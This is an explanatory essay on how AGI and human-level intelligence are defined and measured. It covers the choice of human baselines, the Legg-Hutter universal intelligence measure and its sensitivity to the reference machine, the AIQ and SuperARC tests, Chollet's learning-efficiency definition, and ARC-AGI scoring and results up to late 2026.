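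Yampolskiy concludes that human-level AI is at most equal to AGI, and that AGI is the same as superintelligence. His definition is stricter than the best-per-task standard because it uses the best of all possible agents rather than the best person at each task. It usefully separates "general" from "human-level", but it doesn't clarify what "human-level" means. It is also hard to test whether a system meets the definition, because nobody can list everything that every possible agent could learn. Yampolskiy notes that people differ in generality too, since very few can do research in quantum physics.

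Yampolskiy suggested in the same paper that one agent combining the AI systems of 2020 would outperform any individual on average across all possible domains, though perhaps not humanity as a whole. If he is right on both points, whether such an agent is at human level depends on whether it is compared with individuals or with all of humanity together.

### Baselines that conceal the people

Published human baselines often leave the choice of people unstated. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) finds three hidden parameters in the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks": which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. Yampolskiy's multiplication problem illustrates the effect of conditions. Most adults can't work out 317 times 913 in their heads, but many can with a pencil and a few minutes.

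Readers learn little from an average if they don't know how widely people's scores vary. Suppose people average 50% on a test and a model scores 60%. If people's scores follow a bell curve, the model is at about the 66th percentile when the standard deviation is 25 points, but above the 99th when it is 4 points. Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault point out that anyone who reports an average must already have the individual scores and could publish them.

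Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault's main example is ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles with coloured grids. The ARC Prize Foundation reported that a human panel scored 100% on it. By their account, this meant that at least two people had solved each puzzle within the permitted attempts. The average participant solved 66% of the puzzles they attempted, and the foundation's website also gives a figure of 60%.

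A panel can score 100% when none of its members does. Suppose Ann solves puzzles 1 and 2, Ben solves 2 and 3, and Cem solves 1 and 3. Each person scores 67%, but the panel scores 100% because every puzzle has two solvers. The panel's score also rises with its size. If 30% of people can solve a puzzle, the chance that at least two people will solve it is 85% in a group of ten and 99% in a group of twenty.

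If two people solve a puzzle, that is decent evidence that it is solvable and that its answer makes sense. But comparing a model's score with the panel's 100% applies the best-per-task standard on a small scale, because the model has to solve every puzzle alone, while the people only had to solve them all as a group.

The 66% average is also unreliable. Participants had a fixed amount of time, earned money for correct answers and lost nothing for wrong ones, so they had good reason to skip puzzles that looked hard. Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault therefore think the fair average could be anywhere from 0 to 66%. They are right to be suspicious, but the upper limit is less certain than they suggest, because the foundation counted a puzzle as attempted if someone looked at it for more than five seconds. A person who gave up after ten seconds therefore also lowered the average.

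When outlier experts write the answer key, any mistakes they make cause a different problem. Suppose physicists set a test of 50 research calculations and supply the solutions. If one solution is wrong, a model that does that calculation correctly will lose the mark.

Errors in the answer key matter most for the strongest systems. If the key is wrong on 4 questions out of 50, a perfect system scores 92%, and a weaker one that makes the same mistakes as the experts can score higher. Checking the disputed answers will usually settle a calculation, but few people can follow research-level physics well enough to do it. Where the work calls for judgement, experts may be unable to tell an answer better than their own from a wrong one.

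### Whether models have already reached human level

The choice of people is also central to a dispute that began in *Nature* in February 2026. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that current language models are already general intelligences. They start from a familiar definition, a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", and insist that the standard is an individual human. Johnson, in an article for the University of California, quotes Eddy Keming Chen as saying that people wrongly expect AGI to know everything and solve every problem, when no individual human can.

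The argument has no single decisive test. Instead, Chen and colleagues describe three tiers of increasingly demanding evidence:

- The Turing-test tier covers basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- The expert tier covers gold-medal results at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman tier covers revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

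They judged that the best models had reached the first two. People credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence, so in their view it is unfair to ask more of a machine. They also argue that the third tier can't be a requirement, since few people reach it. ("Superhuman" is an odd name for something a few people have done.)

Comparing models with individuals usefully corrects the best-per-task standard. Hardly anyone has an olympiad gold medal and PhD-level ability in several fields, so a model in the expert tier has done more than almost any person could. But the tiers test the top of the range much more thoroughly than the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories, which nearly everyone can do. A model can therefore pass the expert tier and still lack something that the definition appears to require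 when it refers to "almost all cognitive tasks".

In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to the claim about fairness. In principle, an enormous table listing a good reply to every possible message could hold a conversation, but nobody would call the table intelligent. When a person talks sensibly, listeners also know that a human brain produced the words, and have good reason to think it works much like their own. They don't know this about a machine, so the same conversation is weaker evidence. Another commenter, Daniel Story, notes that Chen and colleagues are inconsistent because they define AGI by the tasks that humans can do, but dismiss objections about tasks that need a body as biased towards humans.

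Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus also published a short reply in *Nature* and expanded it online. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they argue that Chen and colleagues have changed the meaning of AGI. They say the term originally meant flexible, reliable competence in unfamiliar situations, which success on benchmarks doesn't establish. Developers can train models on the tests or on similar material, and the models may then do worse on real problems that differ only slightly.

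They also deny that similar behaviour shows similar abilities. Pigeons can learn to pick out photographs with people in them, including ones they haven't seen before, but few would credit them with abstract reasoning. In one study, language models often rated the reliability of news sources as people did. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to hold back or lower their confidence, while the models still gave confident answers.

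The news study is a better argument for improving the tests than for distrusting behaviour as evidence. Confidence is a behaviour, and a test that scored it would have detected the difference. Testers can also create unfamiliar situations and score behaviour in them. The reply is most convincing as a warning about the tests that make up the tiers. As Subasioglu and Subasioglu put it, a cascade of tests is only as valid as the tests in it, and nobody has shown that the tiers all measure the same property.

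Most of this disagreement would remain even if both sides accepted every test result, because Chen and colleagues ask whether a model does as much as people must do to count as intelligent, while their critics ask whether it is as dependable as a person in a new situation. Aguilera Briones found a similar pattern when applying several families of AGI definition to the claim that AI had arrived because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under definitions based on task performance.

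### Choosing a better reference population

The simplest remedy is to compare systems with the median adult. Testers can recruit a representative sample without looking for specialists, and they avoid the objection that outliers such as Einstein set the standard. But the median adult can hardly do specialised work. A system that can write a ten-line program already outperforms most adults at programming, so its percentile among them is almost no guide to how good a programmer it is.

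One way to avoid this problem is to train the median adult first. Most people don't know the rules of chess, but it seems reasonable to expect a general intelligence to play about as well as an ordinary person who has practised for a month. The standard then becomes the median score of people suitably trained in each task. This is close to Byrnes's idea that AGI is about what one can learn.

This would be a fairer comparison, but with 30 people training for a month on each skill, a test of ten skills would take 300 months of people's time, or 25 years. A month is also an arbitrary choice, long enough to learn to use a supermarket till but far too short for surgery. It isn't obvious what the equivalent of a month's training would be for a model that has already read a large part of the internet.

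Some people would call a system an AGI if it could replace people in more than half of all jobs. A person's result on this test would also depend on whether it counts occupations or workers. No individual has the skills for half of all occupations, but a quick learner with a few weeks' training might be able to do the work that half of all workers do, since so many are cashiers, clerks or assembly workers.

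Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault want benchmark makers to publish the full distribution of scores in a representative sample, rather than choose one kind of person, and to report how the scores relate to factors such as age, education and experience. Readers could then compare a model with the median, the top 1% or the best person, depending on their purpose. For very hard tests, where most people would score close to zero, they suggest narrower groups, such as undergraduates and postdoctoral researchers for advanced mathematics. At a minimum, they ask for results from two people or groups at different points in the distribution, an honest estimate of where those points are, and similar conditions for people and machines.

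This is the best of the three remedies because it shows readers which people were chosen and lets them change the choice, but it is hard to carry out. Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault designed a test, Starburst, in which players work out the physical laws of a fictional universe from observations of its sky. The test takes a person 5 to 50 hours, and they admit they have very little human data for it.

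A full distribution of human scores also doesn't show that a test measures the same thing in people and machines. IQ tests have excellent human data, but OpenAI's o3 scored 136 on one from Mensa Norway, which Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault consider absurdly high.

A separate distribution for each task also doesn't show how people's scores on different tasks are correlated. If a different sample of people took each of the ten tests in the worked example, we couldn't tell from the results whether 1 person in 1,024 or 1 in 11 is above the median on all ten. Finding out how many people a machine matches on every test requires giving all the tests to the same people. That would take each person months if the tasks were as long as METR's newest ones.

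## Scoring an agent over all computable environments

What "human-level" means depends on whether the comparison is with METR's contractors, the median adult or the best person at each task. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to measure intelligence without choosing a comparison group. They thought a rank within a population, such as IQ, was unsuitable for machines, and wanted an absolute scale that could include a person, a dog or a chess computer. They also wanted to avoid a list of tasks, since any list reflects what its makers think is important.

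Legg and Hutter began by collecting human experts' informal definitions of intelligence and condensing them into one, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then defined each part of that phrase mathematically. The "wide range" became every environment that a computer can simulate.

### Agents, environments and rewards

An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that takes those actions and returns observations and rewards. In Legg and Hutter's example, the agent repeatedly guesses whether two tossed coins will show 0, 1 or 2 heads, sees how they land, and gets a dollar if it was right. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess 1, which wins half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent will eventually notice and change its guess. One can describe a chess match or an exam in the same way.

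The agent, $\pi$, is a rule that gives a probability for each possible next action, based on everything that has happened so far. The agent can be a computer program or a person pressing buttons. The environment, $\mu$, is a similar rule for the next observation and reward. The agent may not understand language, so the test uses rewards instead of instructions, as animal trainers do with food.

The measure also needs a way of comparing early rewards with late ones. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 a round, while another explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and earns 1.0 a round from then on. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 to 36. After 1,000 rounds it trails by 900 to 936. A common solution is to discount later rewards, for example by multiplying by 0.95 for every round of delay. But an agent with that discount has little reason to plan more than about 20 rounds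 ahead, and some tasks need longer plans. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The agent's value in an environment is then simply its expected total reward, a number between 0 and 1:

$$V(\pi,\mu)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i\right]$$

### Why simple environments count for more

There are infinitely many computable environments, so giving them all the same positive weight would make the weights add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter set each environment's weight by its Kolmogorov complexity $K(\mu)$, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a random string of the same length usually has no program much shorter than itself. The length of the shortest program depends on the universal computer that runs it, called the reference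 machine.

An environment of complexity $K$ gets the weight $2^{-K}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. This is also the chance of writing one particular program of $K$ bits by tossing a coin for every bit. An agent's universal intelligence is the weighted sum of its values:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V(\pi,\mu)$$

The formula has the same form as the weighted average that describes any benchmark result, but the sum covers every computable environment, and the weights come from program lengths instead of the test maker's judgement.

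Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Nearly everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ also produces those first four terms, but its fifth term is 58. The correct answer on an intelligence test is 10 because the simpler rule is the more sensible guess. If simple environments count for more, agents that make such guesses will earn more reward on average.

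Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, objects that Occam's razor applies to answers, whereas the programs in this measure are questions. Longer programs are harder questions, so arguably they should count for more. Hibbard also recognizes that weight can't keep increasing with length, because when infinitely many environments share a finite total weight, the weights must approach zero as complexity grows. Only a test with an upper limit on complexity could give the hardest environments the most weight. A complex environment isn't necessarily difficult, though. Legg and Hutter describe an extremely complex environment that always gives the maximum reward, so an agent that does nothing does as well as any other.

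The formula puts simple agents in a reasonable order. An agent that acts at random scores low. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets rewards in chess and hardly anywhere else, and chess is complex enough to have very little weight, so Deep Blue scores below a basic learner that only keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards. A learner that remembers two steps does better than one that remembers one, and planning ahead helps further. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier and that no computer can run, scores highest. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, weights each by $2^{-K}$, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

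### How a change of machine can reverse a ranking

In an example with only two environments, A has a complexity of 2 bits and B has a complexity of 5, so their weights are $2^{-2}=0.25$ and $2^{-5}=0.03125$. Agent P earns 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B, and agent Q earns 0.1 in A and 0.9 in B. On a different reference machine, the program for B could take 2 bits and the program for A could take 5.

| | First machine (A: 2 bits, B: 5 bits) | Second machine (A: 5 bits, B: 2 bits) |
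|---|---|---|
| Agent P | 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.03125 × 0.1 = **0.228** | 0.03125 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = **0.053** |
| Agent Q | 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.03125 × 0.9 = **0.053** | 0.03125 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = **0.228** |

P is about four times as intelligent as Q on the first machine and the reverse is true on the second, even though each agent behaves the same way in both cases.

The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of machine can matter. Any universal machine can run another machine's programs if it first loads a translator, much as a laptop can run old console games through an emulator. If the translators in both directions are at most $c$ bits long, switching machines changes the complexity of any object by at most $c$ bits. This change is negligible for a large object, such as when $c$ is a hundred and the object takes a million bits to describe.

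The theorem helps much less here, because the environments with the shortest programs have the most weight. A change of $c$ bits in complexity can multiply or divide a weight by $2^c$. In the example, $c$ is 3, so A's weight fell by a factor of eight and B's rose by the same factor.

An agent's total score can therefore also rise or fall by a factor of up to $2^c$. P is certain to stay ahead of Q on every such machine only if its original score is more than $2^{2c}$ times as high, or 64 times for $c=3$. As $c$ grows, a lead that large becomes impossible. If an environment that always gives the full reward has a complexity of 10 bits, for example, every agent scores at least 1/1,024. Since no agent can score more than 1, none can score more than 1,024 times as high as another. Once $c$ reaches 5, the theorem no longer guarantees the order of any two agents, and a real translator is likely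 to be far longer than 5 bits.

Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the reference machine can change how agents rank. They suggest allowing only very simple reference machines, and expect that switching between them would make little difference to highly intelligent agents. They admit that nobody has found an elegant solution.

### Rigged machines

Hibbard proved that a bad choice of machine can make the measure depend almost entirely on a single task. For any chosen environment, he constructs a machine on which the one-bit program "1" produces that environment and every other environment's program begins with a long row of zeros. With ten zeros, all the other environments together weigh at most 1/1,024, while the chosen one weighs 1/2. An agent's score is then half its reward in the chosen environment, plus at most 0.001. If the chosen environment is chess, Deep Blue will easily outscore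 the basic learner that ranks above it in Legg and Hutter's ordering.

Hibbard's remedy is to measure program length in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, and to set lower and upper limits on length so that no single environment dominates. The physical world can largely be described in numbers, so short programs in such a language should resemble it more closely. This is sensible, but people still choose the tasks by choosing a language they designed for problems they cared about.

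The choice of machine would matter even among ordinary programming languages. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, point out that a machine resembling Lisp, a language built around lists, would give more weight to environments that are easy to describe with lists. One resembling Prolog would give more weight to environments with logical rules. A very complex machine could imitate the real world, so that each challenge had about the weight it has in life, but someone would have to build that machine and decide how often each challenge comes up.

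In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) went further than Hibbard, with Hutter criticising his own measure. They proved that for any agent a computer can run, even one that never does anything, one can choose a reference machine that brings its score as close as one likes to the best possible. They also proved that AIXI, the best possible agent on its own machine, scores almost 0 on some machines where other agents score almost 1. They conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

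Each proof designs an environment and then chooses a machine that gives it nearly all the weight. In the environment that makes AIXI fail, an agent never gets any reward if its first action is the one AIXI would take, and gets full reward forever if it takes any other. The environment that makes doing nothing score very well behaves normally as long as the agent does nothing, but permanently stops giving reward once the agent does anything else. With nearly all the weight on that environment, hardly any agent can improve on doing nothing.

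One could object that nobody would choose such a machine, and Leike and Hutter agree that theirs are unnatural, but it is hard to write a rule that excludes them. One could require that the machine and an ordinary one can run each other's programs with short translators, but a machine rigged to within 0.001 needs only about 10 extra bits to run ordinary programs. The rule also requires somebody to say which machine is ordinary, which is the original problem. Markus Müller looked for natural machines by considering how easily universal machines can simulate one another. He hoped this would settle into a stable set of weights for the machines, but proved that no such set exists.

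These theorems show that the formula doesn't determine a ranking until somebody picks a machine. They don't show that two sensible choices of machine would rank any two real agents differently. We would need experiments to find out whether they do.

### Short programs and what they leave out

Even with a sensible reference machine, nearly all environments have almost no influence on the score. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, observes that almost all environments have a complexity of more than 100 bits, but that an agent's score depends almost entirely on the simpler ones. An environment of 1,000 bits has a weight of $2^{-1000}$, about $10^{-301}$. In most programming languages, the rules of chess take far more than 100 bits, and an environment in which people speak English would take vastly more. Success at almost any task that people are paid to do therefore adds practically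 nothing to the score directly.

The figure of 100 bits is only a rough guide, because the choice of machine determines how weight is distributed among environments. If every program on a machine had to start with 200 wasted bits, that machine would have no environments of 100 bits or fewer. Hibbard makes the point without a figure, noting that on any machine a finite number of environments determines all but an arbitrarily small part of the score.

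A defender can reply that the score measures complex abilities indirectly. An agent that can learn chess from scratch must be good at finding patterns and planning ahead, and those abilities also raise its score in short environments. Memorised chess openings would not help there, so the reply works for the ability to learn but not for knowledge. If much of a language model's usefulness comes from what it has read, that knowledge would probably add little to its score.

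Nobody can calculate the score exactly, either. Confirming that a program is the shortest one for an environment requires knowing what every shorter program does, but some programs never stop, and no general method can identify them. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a practical test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern at all, which nobody can check completely. Statisticians instead test for many particular patterns. If they defined randomness as passing those tests, somebody could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all.

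This is a fair defence of the definition, and it leaves the choice of approximation open. One option is a complexity measure that also counts a program's running time, which makes the measure computable. José Hernández-Orallo had already used one in the C-Test of 1998, in which the test-taker continues letter sequences of calculated complexity. The sequence "a, d, g, j" (next letter m) has a complexity of 9, and "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" (next letter g) has a complexity of 12. Legg and Hutter's main criticism is that the test-taker predicts but never acts, so the C-Test can't measure how well an agent explores.

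### The AIQ test

Legg and Veness turned the formula into a working test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient or AIQ. Instead of calculating complexities, they write programs at random, bit by bit, and use each program as an environment. Short programs come up more often, and each extra bit halves a program's chance of appearing, so the sampling takes care of the weights. The score is a plain average of the agent's rewards over $N$ programs $p_1,\dots,p_N$:

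$$\hat{\Upsilon}(\pi)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{V}(\pi,p_i)$$

The programs are written in BF, a language whose eight symbols move a pointer along a tape of cells, raise or lower the number in a cell, repeat loops, and read input and write output. Legg and Veness added a ninth symbol that writes a random value, so that environments can involve chance. In each round the program reads the agent's recent actions. The first number it writes is the reward, from −100 to 100, and the second is the observation. A program that takes more than 1,000 steps in a round is discarded, which excludes programs that never stop. A random bit determines whether to reverse the sign of all the rewards, so an agent that acts at random scores zero on average.

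They tested six kinds of agent, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. With 100,000 rounds in each environment, the order from lowest to highest was the one they expected:

| Place | Agent | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Random | Picks any action with equal probability |
| 5 | Freq | Usually takes the action with the best average reward, ignoring observations |
| 4 | Q(0) | Learns how much each action is worth after each observation |
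| 3 | Q(λ) | Does the same, but also gives credit to earlier actions that led to a reward |
| 2 | HLQ(λ) | Does the same, and adjusts its own learning rate |
| 1 | MC-AIXI | Builds a model of the environment and plans ahead, as a computable approximation of AIXI |

Every agent scored lower with fewer rounds, and MC-AIXI lost its lead because its more complex model takes longer to learn. The other agents ranked in the same order. Giving MC-AIXI more computation for planning consistently raised its score.

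Legg and Veness then varied the machine. They changed the number of symbols a cell can hold from 5 to 2, 10 and 20, lengthened the observations, and swapped the positions of the reward and the observation. The results were qualitatively the same. This is encouraging, but every variant still used BF, and a different language would be a much harder test. They accept that they have only one data point, though they take some hope from BF being the first machine they tried.

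Vadinský repeated the experiments in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018). The results for Freq and the three Q-learning agents matched the originals well, but those for MC-AIXI did not. Contrary to the original report, changing the number of available actions also had some effect. Vadinský judged the test reliable overall but sensitive to its settings and to the reference machine. In a review from the same year, *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems*, he still considered it the most suitable practical test of its kind.

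The sampled environments are mostly small. Almost 40% of the programs had ten symbols or fewer, and those with fewer than five did nothing very interesting. But by about 30 symbols, many environments seemed incomprehensible to Legg and Veness. The programs are written with nine different symbols and an end marker, so each symbol takes a little over 3 bits, and 30 symbols take about 100 bits. Alexander's 100 bits can therefore encode environments that people find hard to understand, even if those environments have little to do with anything people care about.

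AIQ ranks agents without experts or a fixed set of tasks. It has no human-level mark, because setting one would require people to play the same games. Legg and Hutter suspected that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the human brain specialises in processing information from the senses.

### SuperARC

*SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim, Hector Zenil and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2026) is a more recent test that applies the same theory to language models. A model receives a short sequence and must produce a formula that reproduces it. The idea is that a model that has understood a sequence should be able to describe it briefly. Like the C-Test, it involves no actions or rewards.

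They sort correct answers into three types. For the sequence 0101010101, a model could simply print the ten digits. It could also list the positions of the ones, which are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. Or it could find the rule, which is to write "01" five times. If $\rho_1$ is the share of sequences for which the model finds a rule, $\rho_2$ the share for which it lists positions and $\rho_3$ the share that it prints, the score is

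$$\varphi=\delta_1\rho_1+\frac{\delta_2\rho_2}{10}+\frac{\delta_3\rho_3}{100}$$

Each $\delta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that rises as the answers become simpler relative to the sequences. The researchers estimate complexity by running a very large set of small programs and recording the outputs. A sequence that appears often among the outputs counts as simple.

ChatGPT-4.5 did best of the language models on 100 binary sequences. It reproduced every sequence correctly, but always by listing positions. Its $\delta_2$ was 0.419, so its score was about 0.042 out of 1. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and several others gave some wrong formulas, and most of the remaining models mainly printed the sequence. Newer versions often scored lower than their predecessors. Scores were considerably higher on sequences of ordinary whole numbers. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues attribute this to memorised formulas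 and therefore prefer the binary results.

They conclude that language models are far from the optimum and that further progress requires combining them with symbolic methods. The results only weakly support such a broad claim. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores can't be used to judge current systems. The researchers' own method of estimating complexity got the perfect score in the ranking, but it is also the standard used to score the other entries, and they say it excels by design.

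The penalty for printing is also questionable. When a sequence has no pattern, printing it is close to the best possible answer, but SuperARC gives it at most a hundredth of full credit. Most sequences have no short description. On any given machine, fewer than 1 in 500 binary sequences of a given length have a program at least 10 bits shorter than the sequence. How unfair the penalty is depends on how many of the test's sequences have a rule to find.

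The scores also depend heavily on the factors of 10 and 100. If lists of positions had counted in full, ChatGPT-4.5 would have scored 0.42 instead of 0.04 with the same answers. People chose those factors and the small programs that determine which sequences count as simple, although Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues call the test "human-agnostic". The test does avoid comparing models with people or using human exam questions.

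## Measuring how efficiently a system learns new tasks

The AIQ test and SuperARC both try to measure intelligence without reference to people. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet uses similar mathematics but argues that a human frame of reference is necessary. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns knowledge and experience into skill at unfamiliar tasks. The ARC-AGI tests, which he started, are the best-known attempt to measure this efficiency.

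### How developers can buy skill

If a person plays chess well, we can infer that they are good at learning, since nobody is born knowing chess. We can't infer this about a machine, because its developers may have written the necessary knowledge into it or given it an enormous amount of practice. Chollet calls this "buying" skill. OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of the public being able to play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

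In the extreme case, a program could store a huge table of game situations with a good move for each, and in a new situation play the move listed for the most similar one. A bigger table would make the program a better player without making it any better at learning another game. Chollet concludes that skill at a task the developers knew in advance can't demonstrate intelligence, however hard the task is.

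### Chollet's definition

A measure of learning has to account for what the system knew beforehand, how much it had to learn from, and how unfamiliar the task was. Chollet expresses all of these as fractions of the length of the solution, which is the shortest program that reaches a chosen level of skill at the task. He uses four terms:

- **Scope** is the set of tasks on which one measures the system.
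- **Priors** ($P$) are the share of the solution that the system already contains before training.
- **Experience** ($E$) is the relevant information in the training data that is new to the system, added up over every step of training.
- **Generalization difficulty** ($GD$) is the share of the solution still missing if one has both the untrained system and the shortest program that would have done perfectly in training.

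Generalization difficulty is the least intuitive of these. In Chollet's example, a system learns that −0.75 has the label "false" and 0.15 has the label "true". The simplest rule labels negative numbers "false" and positive numbers "true". That rule fails if the test includes −0.1 with the label "true", but a longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearer one succeeds. Legg and Hutter's measure gives higher scores to agents that prefer the simplest explanation, whereas Chollet thinks that being ready for surprises often takes a longer program.

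The intelligence of a system is then

$$I=\operatorname*{Avg}_{T\,\in\,\text{scope}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T\sum_{C}p_C\,\frac{GD}{P+E}\right]$$

Here $\theta_T$ is the chosen level of skill at task $T$, and $\omega_T$ is the value of reaching it. $C$ is a course of training that brings the system to that level, and $p_C$ is the probability of that course, so a system that only sometimes reaches the level scores lower.

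Suppose two systems, A and B, reach equal skill at a task whose solution is 1,000 bits long. Both start with 200 of those bits, so $P=0.2$, and for both the generalization difficulty is 0.5. A needs 10 examples. Each contains 80 bits that A lacks, and A learns them all, so its experience is $10\times80/1{,}000=0.8$. B needs 10,000 examples. Each contains an average of 8 bits that B lacks, but B learns only a hundredth of them, and the bits it misses still count as new when they appear again. Its experience is $10{,}000\times8/1{,}000=80$.

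| System | Examples | Priors | Experience | $GD/(P+E)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 / 1.0 = **0.5** |
| B | 10,000 | 0.2 | 80 | 0.5 / 80.2 = **0.006** |

A is about 80 times as intelligent as B at this task. Chollet counts relevant new information rather than examples, so the factor isn't 1,000. Giving A another 9,990 examples after it had learned all it needed wouldn't change its score. A system whose developers had written in the entire solution would need no examples, but it would score zero because its generalization difficulty would be zero.

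As with Legg and Hutter's measure, nobody can calculate the exact score, but the choice of reference machine probably matters less here. Switching machines only adds a limited number of bits to a solution that may already be very long, so it hardly changes the system's priors or the generalization difficulty. People also choose the scope and the values $\omega_T$, and those choices matter more.

A speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that efficient learning is all we mean by intelligence, but finds it hard to deny that it is a sign of intelligence. Chollet would probably accept that, since he offers his definition as a useful target for research and says it isn't the only valid one.

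### Puzzles with a few examples

Chollet published the first ARC test, now called ARC-AGI-1, together with his definition. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In one puzzle, a diagonal line grows across the grid until it hits a red obstacle and bounces off. To solve a puzzle, the test-taker has to work out the rule, apply it to a new grid, and get the size of the answer grid and the colour of every cell right.

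The puzzles are designed to hold priors and experience constant rather than measure them. Every test-taker gets the same few examples. The puzzles are also supposed to require only Core Knowledge, a set of assumptions about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and basic geometry that some developmental psychologists think people are born with. The score is the share of puzzles solved, so it measures skill after a fixed amount of experience rather than how much experience a system needs.

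ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but more complicated rules. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, people spend about 300 seconds on an average puzzle, compared with 30 seconds in the first version.

Chollet wanted puzzles for which nobody could easily generate more training data. But a developer can have a model create similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this has happened, whether deliberately or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to the colours that ARC assigns to each number, although the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC.

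Specialised training can also produce high scores in a much smaller system. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that was trained from scratch on ARC data alone. Its designers built the two-dimensional layout of the grids into it. Training and testing took a little over four hours on one graphics processor, and the model solved about 76% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles. It can't hold a conversation or write a program. Its developers gave it this skill in both of the ways Chollet described, through built-in knowledge and through training data.

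### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with games in March 2026. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Each game allows some mix of five keys, an undo button and clicking on a cell. The model is told only that it is playing a game and should try to win. The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers aimed for levels that random play would win no more than once in 10,000 attempts.

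Of the 135 games, 25 are public demonstrations, 55 are for testing commercial models, and 55 are for the foundation's annual contest. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them, so that practice on the public set helps less.

Chollet had checked the original puzzles on three people with high IQs. For ARC-AGI-3, ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore applies to the group as a whole rather than to each person, as it did for the ARC-AGI-2 panel.

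If the AI takes $a$ actions to finish a level and the human baseline is $h$, its score for the level is

$$S=\left[\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)\right]^2$$

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would score 1%. In practice, the foundation saves money by stopping a run at five times the baseline, which lowers the score for a level by at most 4 percentage points. Only actions that affect the game count toward the total, so thinking does not lower the score.

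Later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Suppose an AI matches the baseline on levels 1 and 2, takes twice as many actions on levels 3 and 4, and never finishes level 5. Its score for the game is $(1+2+0.75+1)/15$, or about 32%. If finishing a level were all that mattered, it would get 67%. The final score is the average over all the games.

The foundation has already changed the baseline once. At launch, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, $h$ came from the second-best of ten first-time players, and an AI gained nothing by beating that player. A revision of the paper dated 20 April uses the upper median of the people who finished the level, which is third place among four or five finishers, and gives some credit for beating it. Neither baseline includes the people who failed. If five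 people finish a level in 20, 24, 30, 40 and 60 actions and an AI takes 48, the AI scores 25% under the original rule and 39% under the revised one.

### Results from May 2025 to December 2026

Chollet and colleagues reported in May 2025 that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%. A similar rise on ARC-AGI-3 took only months. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, noted that GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% was poor compared with people's but nearly 20 times that of GPT-5.5, released three months earlier. He thought that if the trend continued, models would master the test by the end of the year.

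| Date | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3: 3% | | |
| March 2026 | | All leading models tested: under 1% | |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5: 90.4% | Claude Opus 5: 30.2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 38.3% |
| September 2026 | | GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% | GPT-6 Astra: 99.9% |
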